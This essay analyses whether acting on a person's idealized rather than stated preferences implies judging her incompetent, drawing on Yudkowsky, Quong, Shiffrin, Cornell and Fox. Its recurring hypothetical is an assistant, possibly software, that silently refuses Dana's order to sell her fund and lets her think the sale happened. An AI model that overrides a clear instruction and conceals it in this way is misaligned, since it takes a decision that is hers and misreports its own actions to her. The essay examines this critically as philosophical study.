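# Does acting on a person's idealized preferences imply a negative judgment of their competence?

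## What it means to act on someone's idealized preferences

An idealized preference, which some writers call an extrapolated preference, is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as fuller information or sounder reasoning. An expressed preference is what the person actually says, orders or chooses. The two often agree, but when they differ, a helper has to decide which to serve. A helper who serves the idealized preference departs from what the person asked for. Many people would take that as an insult, because the helper appears to think they cannot run their own lives. Whether acting this way requires the helper to think so is a question in the philosophy of paternalism, which studies interference with people for their own good.

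In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend to hand it to him, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Fred has expressed a preference for box A, but his idealized preference, the one he would have if he knew where the diamond was, is for box B. Most of us would simply say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the better-informed Fred is so close to the actual one that we skip the step of imagining him.

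Identifying someone's idealized preferences is usually harder. The helper can't observe them directly, so he has to estimate them from what he knows about the person, and he can be wrong. Sometimes there may be nothing to estimate. In *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2018) quotes an admission by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want governments to steer people towards better choices, that if the arrangement of the options strongly affects what customers pick, then the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". Hausman thinks it is hopeless to base public policy on true preferences, because a legislature will never discover them, though a close acquaintance with psychiatric help might perhaps do so. A personal assistant is better placed than a legislature, but its estimates would still be uncertain.

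### The usual idealizations

"Better conditions" means little until someone specifies the conditions. The usual ones are these:

- **More information.** The person knows the relevant facts. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **Better reasoning.** The person has the same facts and thinks longer or more clearly. Yudkowsky imagines someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, who after another week's thought would prefer a plan that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
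- **Steadier will.** The person does what they already think best. A later summary that Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, helped to write includes better self-control among its conditions. The standard example is a smoker who has decided to quit and keeps smoking.
- **Greater coherence.** The person's wishes stop contradicting one another. People are more willing to have an operation when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than when the doctor gives the matching death rate, and a coherent patient would answer both descriptions alike. Coherence alone does not determine which answer that would be.
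- **Further growth of values.** The person becomes more like the one they wish to be. Yudkowsky's Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates him, and a Fred who had outgrown the hatred would look back on the plan with horror.

These can combine, and they differ in how far they take the helper from the person who gave the order. Yudkowsky measures this distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At short distance the person would readily agree once someone explained, at medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks that people helping their friends should stay at short distance, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that helpers extrapolate unreliably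 and have a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives. So one can object to acting on idealized preferences, or defend a limit on it, without judging how competent Fred is.

A person's words and choices can suggest different preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent both by making choices themselves and by writing instructions, with payments that gave them a reason to take care. On average, their choices conveyed their preferences better. An agent that uses someone's past choices to interpret a clumsy instruction is therefore trying to find out what the person wants now, which is not yet idealization. Idealization begins when the helper has understood the instruction and asks what the person would have requested under other conditions.

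### Substitution, with and without coercion

Suppose Dana tells her assistant to sell her shares in an investment fund. The assistant understands the order but does not sell, because it estimates that Dana would keep the shares under better conditions. The assistant may be a person or a piece of software.

The assistant substitutes its estimate of Dana's idealized preference for the conflicting preference she expressed. If it had told her its doubts and then sold the fund as she had asked, it would only have been advising her. If that advice had changed her mind, it would have been following her new instruction by holding the fund.

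Yudkowsky's list of what Fred's friend might do helps distinguish improving the conditions for Fred's choice from choosing for him. The friend could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. Either would help Fred choose well and leave the choice with him. Handing him box B when he asked for box A substitutes the friend's choice for his. Destroying box A with a flamethrower does the same and also removes an option. The friend could also quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred then gets both the box he named and the diamond he wanted, so his two preferences no longer conflict, although he never learns that he guessed wrong. If the friend instead hands over the empty box to teach him care, he follows Fred's order but still decides on Fred's behalf that he needs a lesson.

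Substituting a person's idealized preferences for their stated ones need not restrict their liberty. Dana's assistant has not threatened her or locked her out of anything. If she can access her account, she can sell the fund herself that afternoon, provided she finds out that the assistant hasn't. But the assistant did something other than what she asked without telling her, and many people would object to that even if the fund later rose.

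### Defining paternalism by liberty or by motive

Whether the objection to Dana's assistant is an objection to paternalism depends on how we define paternalism. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin roughly defined it as interference with a person's liberty of action that only that person's own good could justify. His examples were mostly laws, such as those requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets or forbidding people to swim at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty. He deliberately left out measures that do not interfere with liberty, even when they rest on a low view of people's choices. One such measure was giving the poor goods instead of cash in the belief that they would spend the cash on the wrong things.

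This definition is hard to apply to cases without coercion. Dworkin's later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, sets out three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person does not consent, and the agent acts only because he believes it will promote that person's good. He calls the first condition the trickiest to capture. A wife hides her own sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot use them. A father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with.

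Dana's case is just as awkward. She remains free to sell, but Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. If the assistant lets her believe that the sale went through, the first condition therefore probably holds. *Internal and External Paternalism* takes a broader view, counting interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. This covers more of the quiet cases but leaves open what counts as interfering with a decision that Dana has already made.

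Other writers changed the definition more thoroughly. Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, describes how several influential accounts came to identify paternalism by the reason behind an act. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave the example of refusing to help someone build shelves. My refusal is not paternalistic if I am busy, but it is if I refuse because I think you ought to learn carpentry and do not trust you to learn it without a push, even though I have not forced you to do anything or taken anything of yours. In a similar case from Hausman, a student named Martha refuses to help another, Mary, with a mathematics problem because she thinks Mary will gain more by solving it alone. Refusing also saves Martha some trouble. An onlooker sees the same refusal whichever reason moved her, so a definition based only on the refusal and its effect on Mary's liberty cannot distinguish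 refusing for Mary's benefit from refusing for Martha's own convenience.

Shiffrin went further, arguing that even adding to someone's options can be paternalistic. If a person has asked not to have a certain option, perhaps because they fear temptation, and someone supplies it anyway because it would be good for their character, they have more liberty but can still complain of paternalism. Begon also reports a medical case from Daniel Groll. A doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and operates before the patient wakes, though the patient would have agreed. This case counts against defining paternalism as acting contrary to someone's will, although it is not strictly a substitution, since the patient has not yet expressed any preference for the doctor to set aside.

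In all these cases the complaint is that someone has bypassed another person's agency out of distrust. Shiffrin held that a definition of paternalism should explain why people object to it, so if they object to the distrust, the definition should include it. Including it makes paternalism harder to identify, because an observer must find out why the helper acted. Peter de Marneffe pointed out that the helper's reason may differ from the one that justifies the act.

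Hausman accepts the cases but rejects this conclusion. He agrees that paternalism need not involve coercion, but he thinks that the agent's belief in his own better judgment explains why he acts paternalistically and need not be part of the definition. For Hausman, a policy is paternalistic if it aims, for someone's benefit, to replace their decision with the policymaker's in a matter that is properly theirs. If we extend this definition from policies to assistants, holding Dana's fund for her benefit is paternalistic whatever the assistant thinks of her abilities. Calling the act "paternalistic" therefore establishes that a low opinion of Dana lies behind it only if we define paternalism by a negative judgment, as some writers do.

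### The implication claim and its rivals

The implication claim, which is the claim to test, is that a negative judgment of the person's competence motivates every substitution. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong defines a negative judgment as the belief that someone who has the relevant information still lacks the rationality, willpower or emotional control to advance their own good in a particular situation. Applied to Dana, the claim is that her assistant can hold the fund based on an estimate of what she would want only if such a belief about her motivates it.

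This is a strong claim, since a single substitution with a different motive refutes it. It also fails if the assistant thinks poorly of Dana's judgment but that opinion plays no part in the decision to hold. The claim would stand even if the negative judgment were true and acting on it were justified, because it is not about right and wrong.

The implication claim has two rivals. The more modest one is that only some substitutions involve a negative judgment of competence, so each case has to be examined. The other is that idealizing can itself be a form of respect: the assistant holds the fund because it takes Dana's own aims seriously and thinks this order would defeat them. The presence of respect does not by itself refute the implication claim, because respect and distrust can occur together. Someone who hides the cigarettes of a friend who wants to quit is serving the friend's own goal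 because he doubts the friend's willpower. The second rival defeats the implication claim only if a helper can sometimes act out of respect without being moved by doubt.

The question arises for AI because designers can build systems to serve what people would want on reflection, as Yudkowsky proposed for humanity as a whole. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when such a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers users' motivations from their interactions, and lists paternalism among the risks of acting on those inferences.

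Judging a particular case involves five questions. The first is what counts as a negative judgment, since "competence" is loose enough to support either answer. The second is which shortcoming the idealization corrects, because an assistant that only supplies a missing fact may think nothing bad of Dana. The third is what motivates the act, because a helper can hold a low opinion without acting on it. The fourth is why the assistant did not consult Dana, who could have answered for herself. The last is whether the act respects her, as claimed, because testing that depends on the other four answers.

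## Fixing what counts as a negative judgment of competence

Suppose Dana asks her assistant why it held the fund, and it answers that it thinks well of her but expected her to regret the sale. Dana may take this as an admission that the assistant doubts her competence, while a friend of hers may not. They could agree on every fact and still disagree, because "competence" can mean what Dana is able to do, how well she is likely to do this time, or how she compares with the assistant. The implication claim is much easier to establish in some of these senses than in others, so anyone judging the case has to choose a sense before looking at the evidence and keep to it.

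### Quong's two conditions

Quong set out his definition in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), a book that argues against having the state promote particular ideas of the good life. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes its two conditions, which come to this:

1. An agent, A, attempts to improve the "welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests, or values" of another agent, B, with regard to a particular decision or situation that B faces.
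2. A negative judgment motivates A's act. The judgment is about B's ability, assuming that B has the relevant information, to make the right decision or manage the situation in a way that will effectively advance those same things.

Quong calls this a judgmental definition, since an act counts as paternalistic only if A has judged B in this way.

The last item on the first condition's list matters most for idealized preferences. People who act on these preferences often say in their defence that they are not imposing their own idea of what is good. Dana's assistant might say that it held the fund because she wants a comfortable retirement, and that it has no opinion on whether she ought to want one. This distinguishes it from a helper who holds the fund because he thinks everyone should save more, but the assistant still falls under the first condition, because advancing Dana's values is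 on the list. It was also trying to improve how well her values were served, even if it insists that it was only carrying out her deeper wishes, as an executor carries out a will. It departed from her order because it expected that to serve her values better.

Fox gives an example of paternalism that serves the other person's own goal. Angus has decided to quit smoking. His brother Malcolm knows that Angus has failed before, that he tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, and that the first week is the hardest. So first thing every morning Malcolm buys up all the cartons of that brand in the local shops. He violates no right of Angus's, and he may even add to Angus's freedom by helping him carry out his decision. Fox still thinks this is a clear case of paternalism, because Malcolm distrusts Angus's ability to follow through and goes behind his back instead of talking to him. On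 Quong's definition, Malcolm meets the first condition by serving Angus's values, and he counts as a paternalist because he doubts Angus's willpower.

The first condition excludes some cases. If the assistant holds the fund because its maker earns a fee for every month Dana stays invested, it is not trying to improve anything of hers. But then it is not acting on her idealized preference either, even if it tells her otherwise. Genuine substitutions nearly always meet the first condition, so the answer depends on the second.

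**Ability.** The judgment has to be about a lack of rationality, willpower or emotional control. Thinking that someone has made the wrong choice is not enough, and neither is predicting that people will miss something good if left to themselves. In *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, Sládeček (2024) imagines officials who build a road to a remote and beautiful landscape. They expect that hardly anyone would otherwise make the journey and learn to love the place, because it is very hard to reach. Sládeček uses the example to object to Quong, who in his view overlooks poor access as a reason why people fail to appreciate valuable things. It also shows that a helper can expect people to miss out without doubting their abilities.

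Fred's friend makes no negative judgment in handing over box B, because he has no doubt that Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. But the definition's proviso about relevant information is slightly ambiguous. It could limit the definition to people who actually have the information, or it could mean that A's judgment is about how B would do if B had it. Suppose a doctor keeps a test result from a patient because he thinks she would decide badly even if she knew it. On the first reading, he would make no negative judgment of her competence because she lacks the information, even though he withheld it and plainly distrusts her. The second reading is better, and applying it means asking what the helper thinks B would do after learning the facts.

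"Information" should also not include everything a wiser person would notice. If Dana knows the fund's price, its history and her own retirement date, and still draws the wrong conclusion from them, her problem is not a lack of information.

**The particular situation.** A judgment can be negative in Quong's sense even if it concerns only the decision at hand. Suppose the assistant admires Dana and trusts her with everything except her investments in the week of a market crash, when it thinks fear overrides her judgment. That is still a negative judgment of her competence. A low opinion of her on some other subject is irrelevant. If the assistant thinks she is hopeless at remembering birthdays, it has not thereby judged her ability to manage the fund.

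The narrower the situation, however, the closer a negative judgment comes to a plain forecast that B will get this decision wrong. Quong allows that the lack of ability may be temporary, but if every mistake counted as a temporary lack of ability, "lacks the ability" would mean no more than "is mistaken". We can distinguish the two by how the helper explains the mistake it expects. A helper that expects a mistake because Dana panics has found a shortfall of the kind Quong names, but one that expects a mistake because important news came out an hour after she sent her order has not. Sometimes a helper has no explanation, only a record showing that Dana usually reverses orders like this one within the week. Quong's wording does not clearly settle that case. The record supports a forecast of error, but calling that forecast a judgment of her ability would require some further belief about why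 she reverses her orders.

### Shiffrin's comparison

Quong developed his definition partly in response to Shiffrin, whose article of 2000 set out four conditions. Behaviour by A toward B is paternalistic, on her account, when

- A aims to have, or to avoid having, an effect on B or on B's sphere of legitimate agency;
- A's judgment or agency takes the place of B's;
- the behaviour concerns B's own interests, or matters that legitimately lie within B's control; and
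- A acts on the grounds that, on those matters, A's judgment or agency is, or is likely to be, "in some respect, superior to B's".

On Shiffrin's account, A can act paternalistically without trying to benefit B. She describes a discussion after a philosophy talk in which an audience member is asking an important question badly. Another philosopher, afraid that the speaker will never address it, interrupts to ask it properly. She may care only about hearing the answer, but Shiffrin considers this paternalism because she has taken over something that was his to do, thinking she would do it better. Quong thought this account counted too many acts as paternalistic, so his first condition requires an attempt to improve B's good. Fox doubts that this change helps, because both philosophers want an answer, so the one who interrupts is also advancing an interest of the other's.

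The important difference for idealized preferences is in Shiffrin's last condition, which requires only a comparative judgment. A must think that A's own judgment or agency is in some respect superior to B's on a matter that is B's to decide, but A doesn't have to think that B falls below any standard. For example, a chess grandmaster can expect to find a better move than a strong club player whose ability she admires. The words "likely to be" and "in some respect" make the condition even easier to meet, because A doesn't have to be certain of being right or confident of being the better judge overall.

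Dana's case meets all four conditions if the assistant holds the fund because it expects its estimate to fit her better than her own order does. The assistant then regards its judgment of what serves her as likely to be superior, in this respect, to the one she expressed, and it replaces her decision about her own fund with its own. This argument doesn't depend on what Dana is like, and would hold even if she were the best investor in the country and had merely missed a headline. So if a comparative judgment counts as a negative judgment, the implication claim holds for almost every substitution.

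There are a few exceptions. A clerk might hold the fund because his manager has estimated what Dana would want, even though he thinks her order is sensible. Or Dana might have told her assistant last year to ignore any order to sell during a crash. If the assistant follows that instruction, it is mainly preferring one of Dana's judgments to another, although it still has to decide whether this is the sort of day she had in mind. More generally, knowing more may not amount to having better judgment. Fred's friend is no better than Fred at weighing evidence and simply knows which box the diamond is in. The phrase "in some respect" suggests that a better-founded conclusion is enough for Shiffrin. Someone who takes "judgment" to mean the faculty of judging would exempt the many cases like Fred's.

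On Quong's definition, the implication claim does not follow from this, because the assistant can expect its estimate to be better than Dana's order without believing that she lacks rationality, willpower or emotional control. The same act, done for the same reason, can therefore confirm the implication claim on Shiffrin's account and refute it on Quong's. Two people who disagree about whether acting on idealized preferences is insulting may simply be using different accounts.

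A helper that acts on an estimate of what Dana would want has to think that it is better placed than she is to decide about her fund, but it does not have to think that it runs its own affairs better than she runs hers. A doctor who smokes heavily can still be right about what his patient should do. Quong has the second, more arrogant comparison in mind when he complains that paternalists set themselves above others. He says they frequently think that the other person lacks the judgment or willpower to choose well, but do not think this of themselves. That may be true of many helpers, but someone who trusts his own estimate over Dana's order does not necessarily think this way.

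### What the act expresses

Quong and Shiffrin both locate the judgment in the helper's mind. Cornell disagrees in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, arguing that an act is paternalistic because of what it expresses. On his account, A's action is paternalistic toward B if and only if it benefits B in some way, even if not on balance, and implicitly expresses that A knows better than B what will benefit B. He extends this to cases of weak will, where the act expresses that A is the better agent.

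It follows that people can be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks because she wants to protect the rare lichens there. She has not thought about climbers. But there have been recent accidents on one challenging ledge, and a climber who can no longer use it might reasonably take the sign to mean that the authorities think they know better. Similarly, a father buys his adult daughter a business suit, sincerely expecting her to like it, although she has never wanted to work in an office. Cornell thinks that both the ranger and the father have been paternalistic, and that explaining what they intended does not necessarily remove the wrong.

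Cornell's broader reason is that our intentions rarely affect whether we may do something. He borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Alfred, who wants to kill his sick wife, buys what he thinks is poison. It is actually the only cure for her illness. Alfred may still give it to her, however badly we think of him. Cornell also points out that people treat paternalism as a reason not to adopt a proposal. If a constituent asks a legislator to vote against a motorcycle helmet law because it is paternalistic, it would be strange for the legislator to respond by trying to guess her colleagues' motives.

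Cornell works out what an act expresses by looking at which justifications are available for it, whether or not anyone had them in mind. For example, a government that puts the clocks forward in summer gets people out of bed earlier for their own benefit. The policy is not insulting, because the government can justify it without doubting any citizen's judgment, since one person cannot shift the whole country's working day alone. By the same test, if Dana's order contained an obvious typing error, such as an instruction to sell ten times as many shares as she owns, the assistant has an inoffensive reason for holding off. But if her order was clear and nothing had changed since, it is hard to find a reason for silently ignoring it that does not reflect badly on her.

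Cornell thinks that some implied criticisms are not insults. A friend who implies that you have more of a sweet tooth than he does claims superiority in one small respect, and he can still treat you as an equal. The offence grows as the implied superiority becomes more general. Cornell also denies that being right is a defence. A stranger who tells you in the street that you are overweight may be right and still insult you. So even if the fund rises after the assistant refuses to sell it, Dana may still have had grounds for complaint.

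Fox objects that this makes far too many actions paternalistic. He says that on Cornell's account, an action is paternalistic if someone who knows nothing of the agent's motives could reasonably interpret it as paternalistic. That would include the ranger's action, even though the ranger was thinking only of lichens. Cornell would accept that consequence, and for some purposes he may be right to. But the implication claim is about what motivates a substitution, and an act can express distrust that nobody felt. So Cornell's account cannot establish that the assistant acted on a low opinion of Dana, though it can help explain why she is offended.

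### Four readings compared

The phrase "negative judgment" therefore has at least four possible readings, and the implication claim fares differently on each.

| Reading | Whose account | Is it present in every substitution? | Verdict on the implication claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| B lacks the ability | Quong | No. The helper may think B able but uninformed. | Does not follow. It depends on the case. |
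| B will err this time | A loose reading of Quong | Nearly always. The helper thinks B's order misses what B would want. | Does not follow, because able people make mistakes. |
| A judges better | Shiffrin | Nearly always. The helper trusts its estimate over B's order. | Holds almost always, if a comparison is enough. |
| The act expresses that A knows better | Cornell | Often. It depends on the context and on what else could justify the act. | Remains open, because what an act expresses may not be what motivated it. |

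A reader can use the table by writing the helper's reason as a plain sentence. "Dana can't keep her head in a crash" is about her ability. "Dana's order is a mistake" forecasts an error, and "I know more about this fund than Dana does" compares her knowledge with the helper's. A reason that doesn't mention her judgment may still leave open what the act expresses.

People usually go wrong here by switching between readings of "negative judgment of competence" partway through an argument. A critic shows that the assistant trusted its own estimate over Dana's order and concludes that it thinks she is incompetent. But Dana can be an excellent judge of the matter even if the assistant is a better one. The mistake is tempting because "I judge this better than you do" can sound like "you judge this badly." Defenders make the opposite mistake when they show that the assistant never doubted Dana's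 abilities and conclude that she has no complaint. The fund was hers to decide about, and she might well resent the comparison alone.

Since the implication claim is about competence, it should be tested using Quong's reading in the strict sense, which requires a lack of ability. A finding that the helper expected an error, or trusted itself more, is still worth recording, but separately from negative judgments of competence.

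### Why a negative judgment might wrong someone

A helper who did make a negative judgment in Quong's sense may still ask what is so bad about that. Quong could not reply that each of us is the best judge of our own good. Sládeček explains that Quong rejects this argument and accepts that other people often know better than we do how to reach our goals, and sometimes even which goals are worth having. So Quong can grant that the assistant was right about the fund and still think it did something presumptively wrong to Dana.

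His own argument is about moral status, and it draws on the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, citizens count as free and equal because they have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets people understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other, usually called the second moral power, is the capacity to form a conception of the good, revise it and rationally pursue it. It is this second power that paternalism slights, by treating an adult as if she could not work out what is good for her and go after it. The argument runs in four steps:

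1. When A acts paternalistically toward B, A makes a negative judgment about B's rationality, willpower or emotional control.
2. In making that judgment, A denies that B has a moral status equal to A's own, or diminishes B's moral status, or does both.
3. It is wrong to deny someone's equal moral status or to diminish their moral status.
4. Therefore paternalism is presumptively wrong.

"Presumptively" means that the wrong counts against the act but can be outweighed, for instance by a large enough benefit to B. Still, if the argument works, Dana has a complaint whenever her assistant acts on a low view of her abilities, even if it meant well and things turned out well.

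Most of the problems arise in the step from the negative judgment to the denial of status. It is hard to see how a belief can wrong someone if the evidence supports it. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, discusses an example that David Enoch, a philosopher of law, takes from Quong. A friend asks to borrow money, and you are sure that he will spend it on something that makes him worse off. Enoch sees nothing wrong in believing this if it is true. If you wrong your friend, you do so by acting on the belief, since it is his life and he can fairly ask what business it is of yours. Fox cites Enoch's related remark that we have no moral right to demand that other people think well of us. Quong could agree that the belief alone is innocent, since his definition concerns acts. But then something other than the belief must explain why acting on it denies anyone's status.

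A related problem is that a person can make an error without lacking an ability. A pianist who plays a wrong note can still play the piano. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe, whom Cornell quotes with approval, observes that errors in practical judgment are normal, so if we suppose that someone is wrong about what is best for him, we imply only that his rationality is as imperfect as everybody else's. If Dana's assistant treats her as imperfect only in this way, it has not treated her as someone who lacks the second moral power, and it may not have made a negative judgment in Quong's strict sense.

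Negative judgments of competence also can't affect a person's moral status. People have equal moral status whatever their talents, so Dana matters as much as her neighbour even though she is worse with money. If someone insisted that equal status requires us to treat people as equally good at choosing when they plainly are not, a paternalist could reasonably reject that kind of equality. These judgments can affect social status, which consists in how others regard us and how we come to regard ourselves as a result. If Dana's colleagues learn that her assistant overrules her, some of them may think less of her. That is a harm, but whether it occurs depends on who finds out and what they are like.

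Quong anticipated part of this. He grants that people differ in how well they choose and pursue their ends. But as Sládeček explains his view, everyone above a certain threshold has the second moral power, however much they differ above it, and it is presumptively wrong to treat someone as though they fell below it. Quong adds that critics who deny that paternalistic policies are presumptively wrong would have to maintain that such policies pose no threat at all to citizens' moral status.

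The threshold answers the charge that Quong ignores differences in ability, but it makes the problem about error worse, because an assistant that expects Dana to misjudge one sale is not placing her anywhere near the bottom of the range. A policy can hardly threaten a status that people have regardless of what anyone thinks of them, though it can threaten their standing with other people, and that seems to be what gives Quong's question its force. His argument is much weaker against a single correction than against a helper who manages someone and has stopped treating her decisions as decisions at all.

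Sládeček endorses another criticism, from the philosopher David Birks, that the argument gives no way to distinguish serious interventions from trivial ones. If a man spends his days counting blades of grass, most of us think we should leave him alone. We are far more willing to stop him from taking pills that would help him count but might kill him. Yet either intervention would treat him as unable to pursue his own good, so the wrong to his status should be the same. Quong can reply that, even if the wrong is the same, the benefit of intervening outweighs it only in the case of the pills. This reply preserves both verdicts, but it means that the argument from status does not help determine which interventions are worse.

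Quong's argument from moral status may also depend on the appeal to autonomy that he wanted to replace. Many opponents of paternalism appeal to autonomy, the idea that people are entitled to run their own lives even when they do it badly. Quong thinks this permits too much, since it would allow paternalism whenever interference protected someone's capacity to choose later on. He also thinks it treats autonomy as a supreme good, which a person who prefers life in a monastery need not accept. But if we ask why it is disrespectful to treat Dana as a poor judge of her own good, the natural answer is that her life is hers to run. If the argument from moral status needs that answer, it rests on autonomy after all, and the negative judgment matters less than it seemed to. Dana could complain that the decision belonged to her even if her assistant thought her judgment was excellent.

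Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, raises another objection to the judgmental account. He thinks Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is at least presumptively wrong and we have a duty to reduce the amount of wrongness in the world. The demands could become excessive because the wrong would depend on what people privately thought of one another every time they helped. Quong could deny that we have such a sweeping duty, or say that it lapses when fulfilling it is too burdensome. Either way, Volberg's objection concerns how wrong paternalism is and what we must do about it, so one can still use Quong's definition to describe what a helper thought.

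### Belief and motive

Fox's main objection does affect how we describe a negative judgment. Quong treats it as a belief, and Fox replies that factual beliefs do not motivate anyone by themselves. The belief that the Earth is round affects a sailor's plans only if he wants to get somewhere, such as India. Malcolm believes that Angus will give in at the sight of his favourite brand, but a shopkeeper could believe the same and order more cartons. The belief led Malcolm to buy the cigarettes because he also wanted his brother to succeed.

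We can repair the definition by reading "motivated by a negative judgment" as shorthand for a belief together with an aim. Quong's first condition already includes an aim, since A attempts to improve B's good. Fox thinks this is still too loose, because we can promote someone's good without caring about them. He imagines an impartial utilitarian who goes around interfering in people's lives to maximize total happiness, and who may make you happier without having any concern for you. In the case of the botched question, a colleague might interrupt because she is embarrassed for the man and wants his ordeal to end, or because she wants the audience to hear a good answer. Fox would call her paternalistic only if she acted for the man's sake.

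Fox also argues that paternalism carries no special insult. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, he distinguishes appraisal respect, which we earn by being good at something, from recognition respect, which others owe us simply as moral agents. If he refused to admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player, he would be mistaken, and she could think him a fool, but he would not have wronged her. Paternalism insults someone by taking over a decision that belongs to her. This fails to give her recognition respect, just as burglary fails to give it to the victim. Fox even thinks that the paternalist's concern for the other person softens the insult and partly excuses him when he is wrong, because it acknowledges that she matters for her own sake.

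If Fox is right, an assistant with a low opinion of Dana's financial skill withholds only appraisal respect, to which she has no moral claim, and her real grievance is that it overrode her. The two may be hard to separate in practice, since people often override others because they have a low opinion of them. But his analysis improves how we look for a motive, because it leads us to record both what the helper wanted and what it believed about the person. Dana's assistant may want her to retire on time and believe either that she panics in a crash or that she has not yet heard about a merger announced that morning. The aim is equally benevolent in both cases, but only the belief that she panics is a negative judgment of her competence.

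## Identifying which shortcoming the idealization corrects

When Dana orders her assistant to sell her fund and it holds the fund instead, it is comparing her with an imagined Dana who would not sell. The difference between the two shows what the assistant thinks went wrong with the order. If the imagined Dana has only read more news, the assistant need not doubt any of the real Dana's abilities, but if she is also calmer, it probably does doubt one. The next step in judging the case is therefore to write down exactly how they differ.

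Suppose Dana has $100,000 in the fund and ten years until she retires. The fund charges 1% a year and a rival charges 0.3%, so moving would save her $700 a year, or $7,000 by retirement if we ignore growth. Leaving costs a one-time fee of $2,000, so moving is clearly worthwhile. Then, this morning, the fund announces that it will cut its charge to 0.4%. Moving would now save only $100 a year, or $1,000 in all, which is less than the fee. In each of the following variants, Dana orders the sale and the assistant keeps the fund instead of selling, for her benefit.

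- **Missed news.** Dana has not seen the announcement.
- **Miscalculation.** She has read it, but she misplaces a decimal point and thinks that moving will still save her $1,000 a year.
- **Panic.** She has done the sums correctly and decided to stay. Then the market falls sharply and she sells in fright.
- **Conflicting aims.** She is calm and her sums are right. When she thinks about her pension, she says that nothing matters more than retiring on time. When she thinks about her daughter, she says that nothing matters more than helping her buy a house. The money can't do both, and today she was thinking about her daughter.
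- **Different values.** She is informed, calm and consistent, and she wants to spend the money on a sailing boat. The assistant estimates that a wiser Dana would care less about boats and more about security.

### Missing information

If Dana has missed the news, her order was sensible given what she knew. The assistant expects that she would cancel it after reading the announcement, which assumes that she is competent. If the assistant thought she was hopeless with money, it would have no reason to predict that she would do the new sum correctly and act on the answer. So, like Fred's friend, the assistant has made no negative judgment in Quong's sense.

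Some philosophers have used a much more demanding version of this idealization to explain what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, summarizes these full-information accounts as holding that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the ways her life might go. The accounts address a problem with the simpler idea that people benefit from getting what they want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable.

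Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed two influential versions. Brandt asked what a person would want given the information available. Railton imagined a fully informed version of the person who considers her actual situation, and held that what is good for her is what this informed self would want her to want. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that someone who already knew everything might have no desire to read or learn. That doesn't settle whether an ignorant person has an interest in reading. Railton's version avoids this problem because an informed Dana who has no use for a newspaper could still want the actual Dana to read one.

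According to Sobel, the extra information is meant to give the person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best by cleansing her palate between flavours and varying the order. The testers can see that these precautions make sense without knowing her favourite beforehand. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because she has a false picture of it wants it, in a sense, only as she imagines it.

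Sobel had earlier been one of the critics, arguing in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. He doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life open to her, and one of his examples was first kisses. After several, a person can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone would. Rosati questioned the informed self's authority. As Norlin reports, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and Dana may have no reason to follow the opinions of a self that has absorbed every fact about every possible life.

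These criticisms weaken the assistant's claim to know what a fully informed Dana would want, but they also make it harder to accuse the assistant of thinking her incompetent. If no human being could have full information, lacking it is no sign of incompetence. The assistant lacks it too, and so does the best investor in the country, who hasn't experienced every retirement she might have.

But "fully informed" can include more than information. Railton also required the informed self to think without error and take sensible means to its own ends. So an assistant could appeal to what a fully informed Dana would want, even though the imagined Dana differs from the real one mainly in being better at arithmetic. Anyone who relies on the phrase should say which part of the idealization changes the decision.

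### How much understanding counts as having the information

Suppose Dana knows that the boat would reduce her retirement income by a fifth but has never pictured living on the smaller income. It is unclear whether she has the relevant information. *On the limits of idealized values* lists full access to the relevant information and vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts as separate idealizations. Sobel's forecast combines them, since it includes what an option would feel like. If we accept this broader idea of information, Quong's proviso excuses a great deal, because a helper can say of almost any bad decision that the person hadn't really taken in the facts.

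The reason the understanding is missing matters. Sobel also mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tried it. Nobody can know the taste without trying it, so we can correct for her ignorance without doubting any ability. Dana's case is different if most adults could picture the smaller income from the figure and she hasn't because she avoids thinking about old age. An assistant that corrects for this doubts how well she reasons about her own future.

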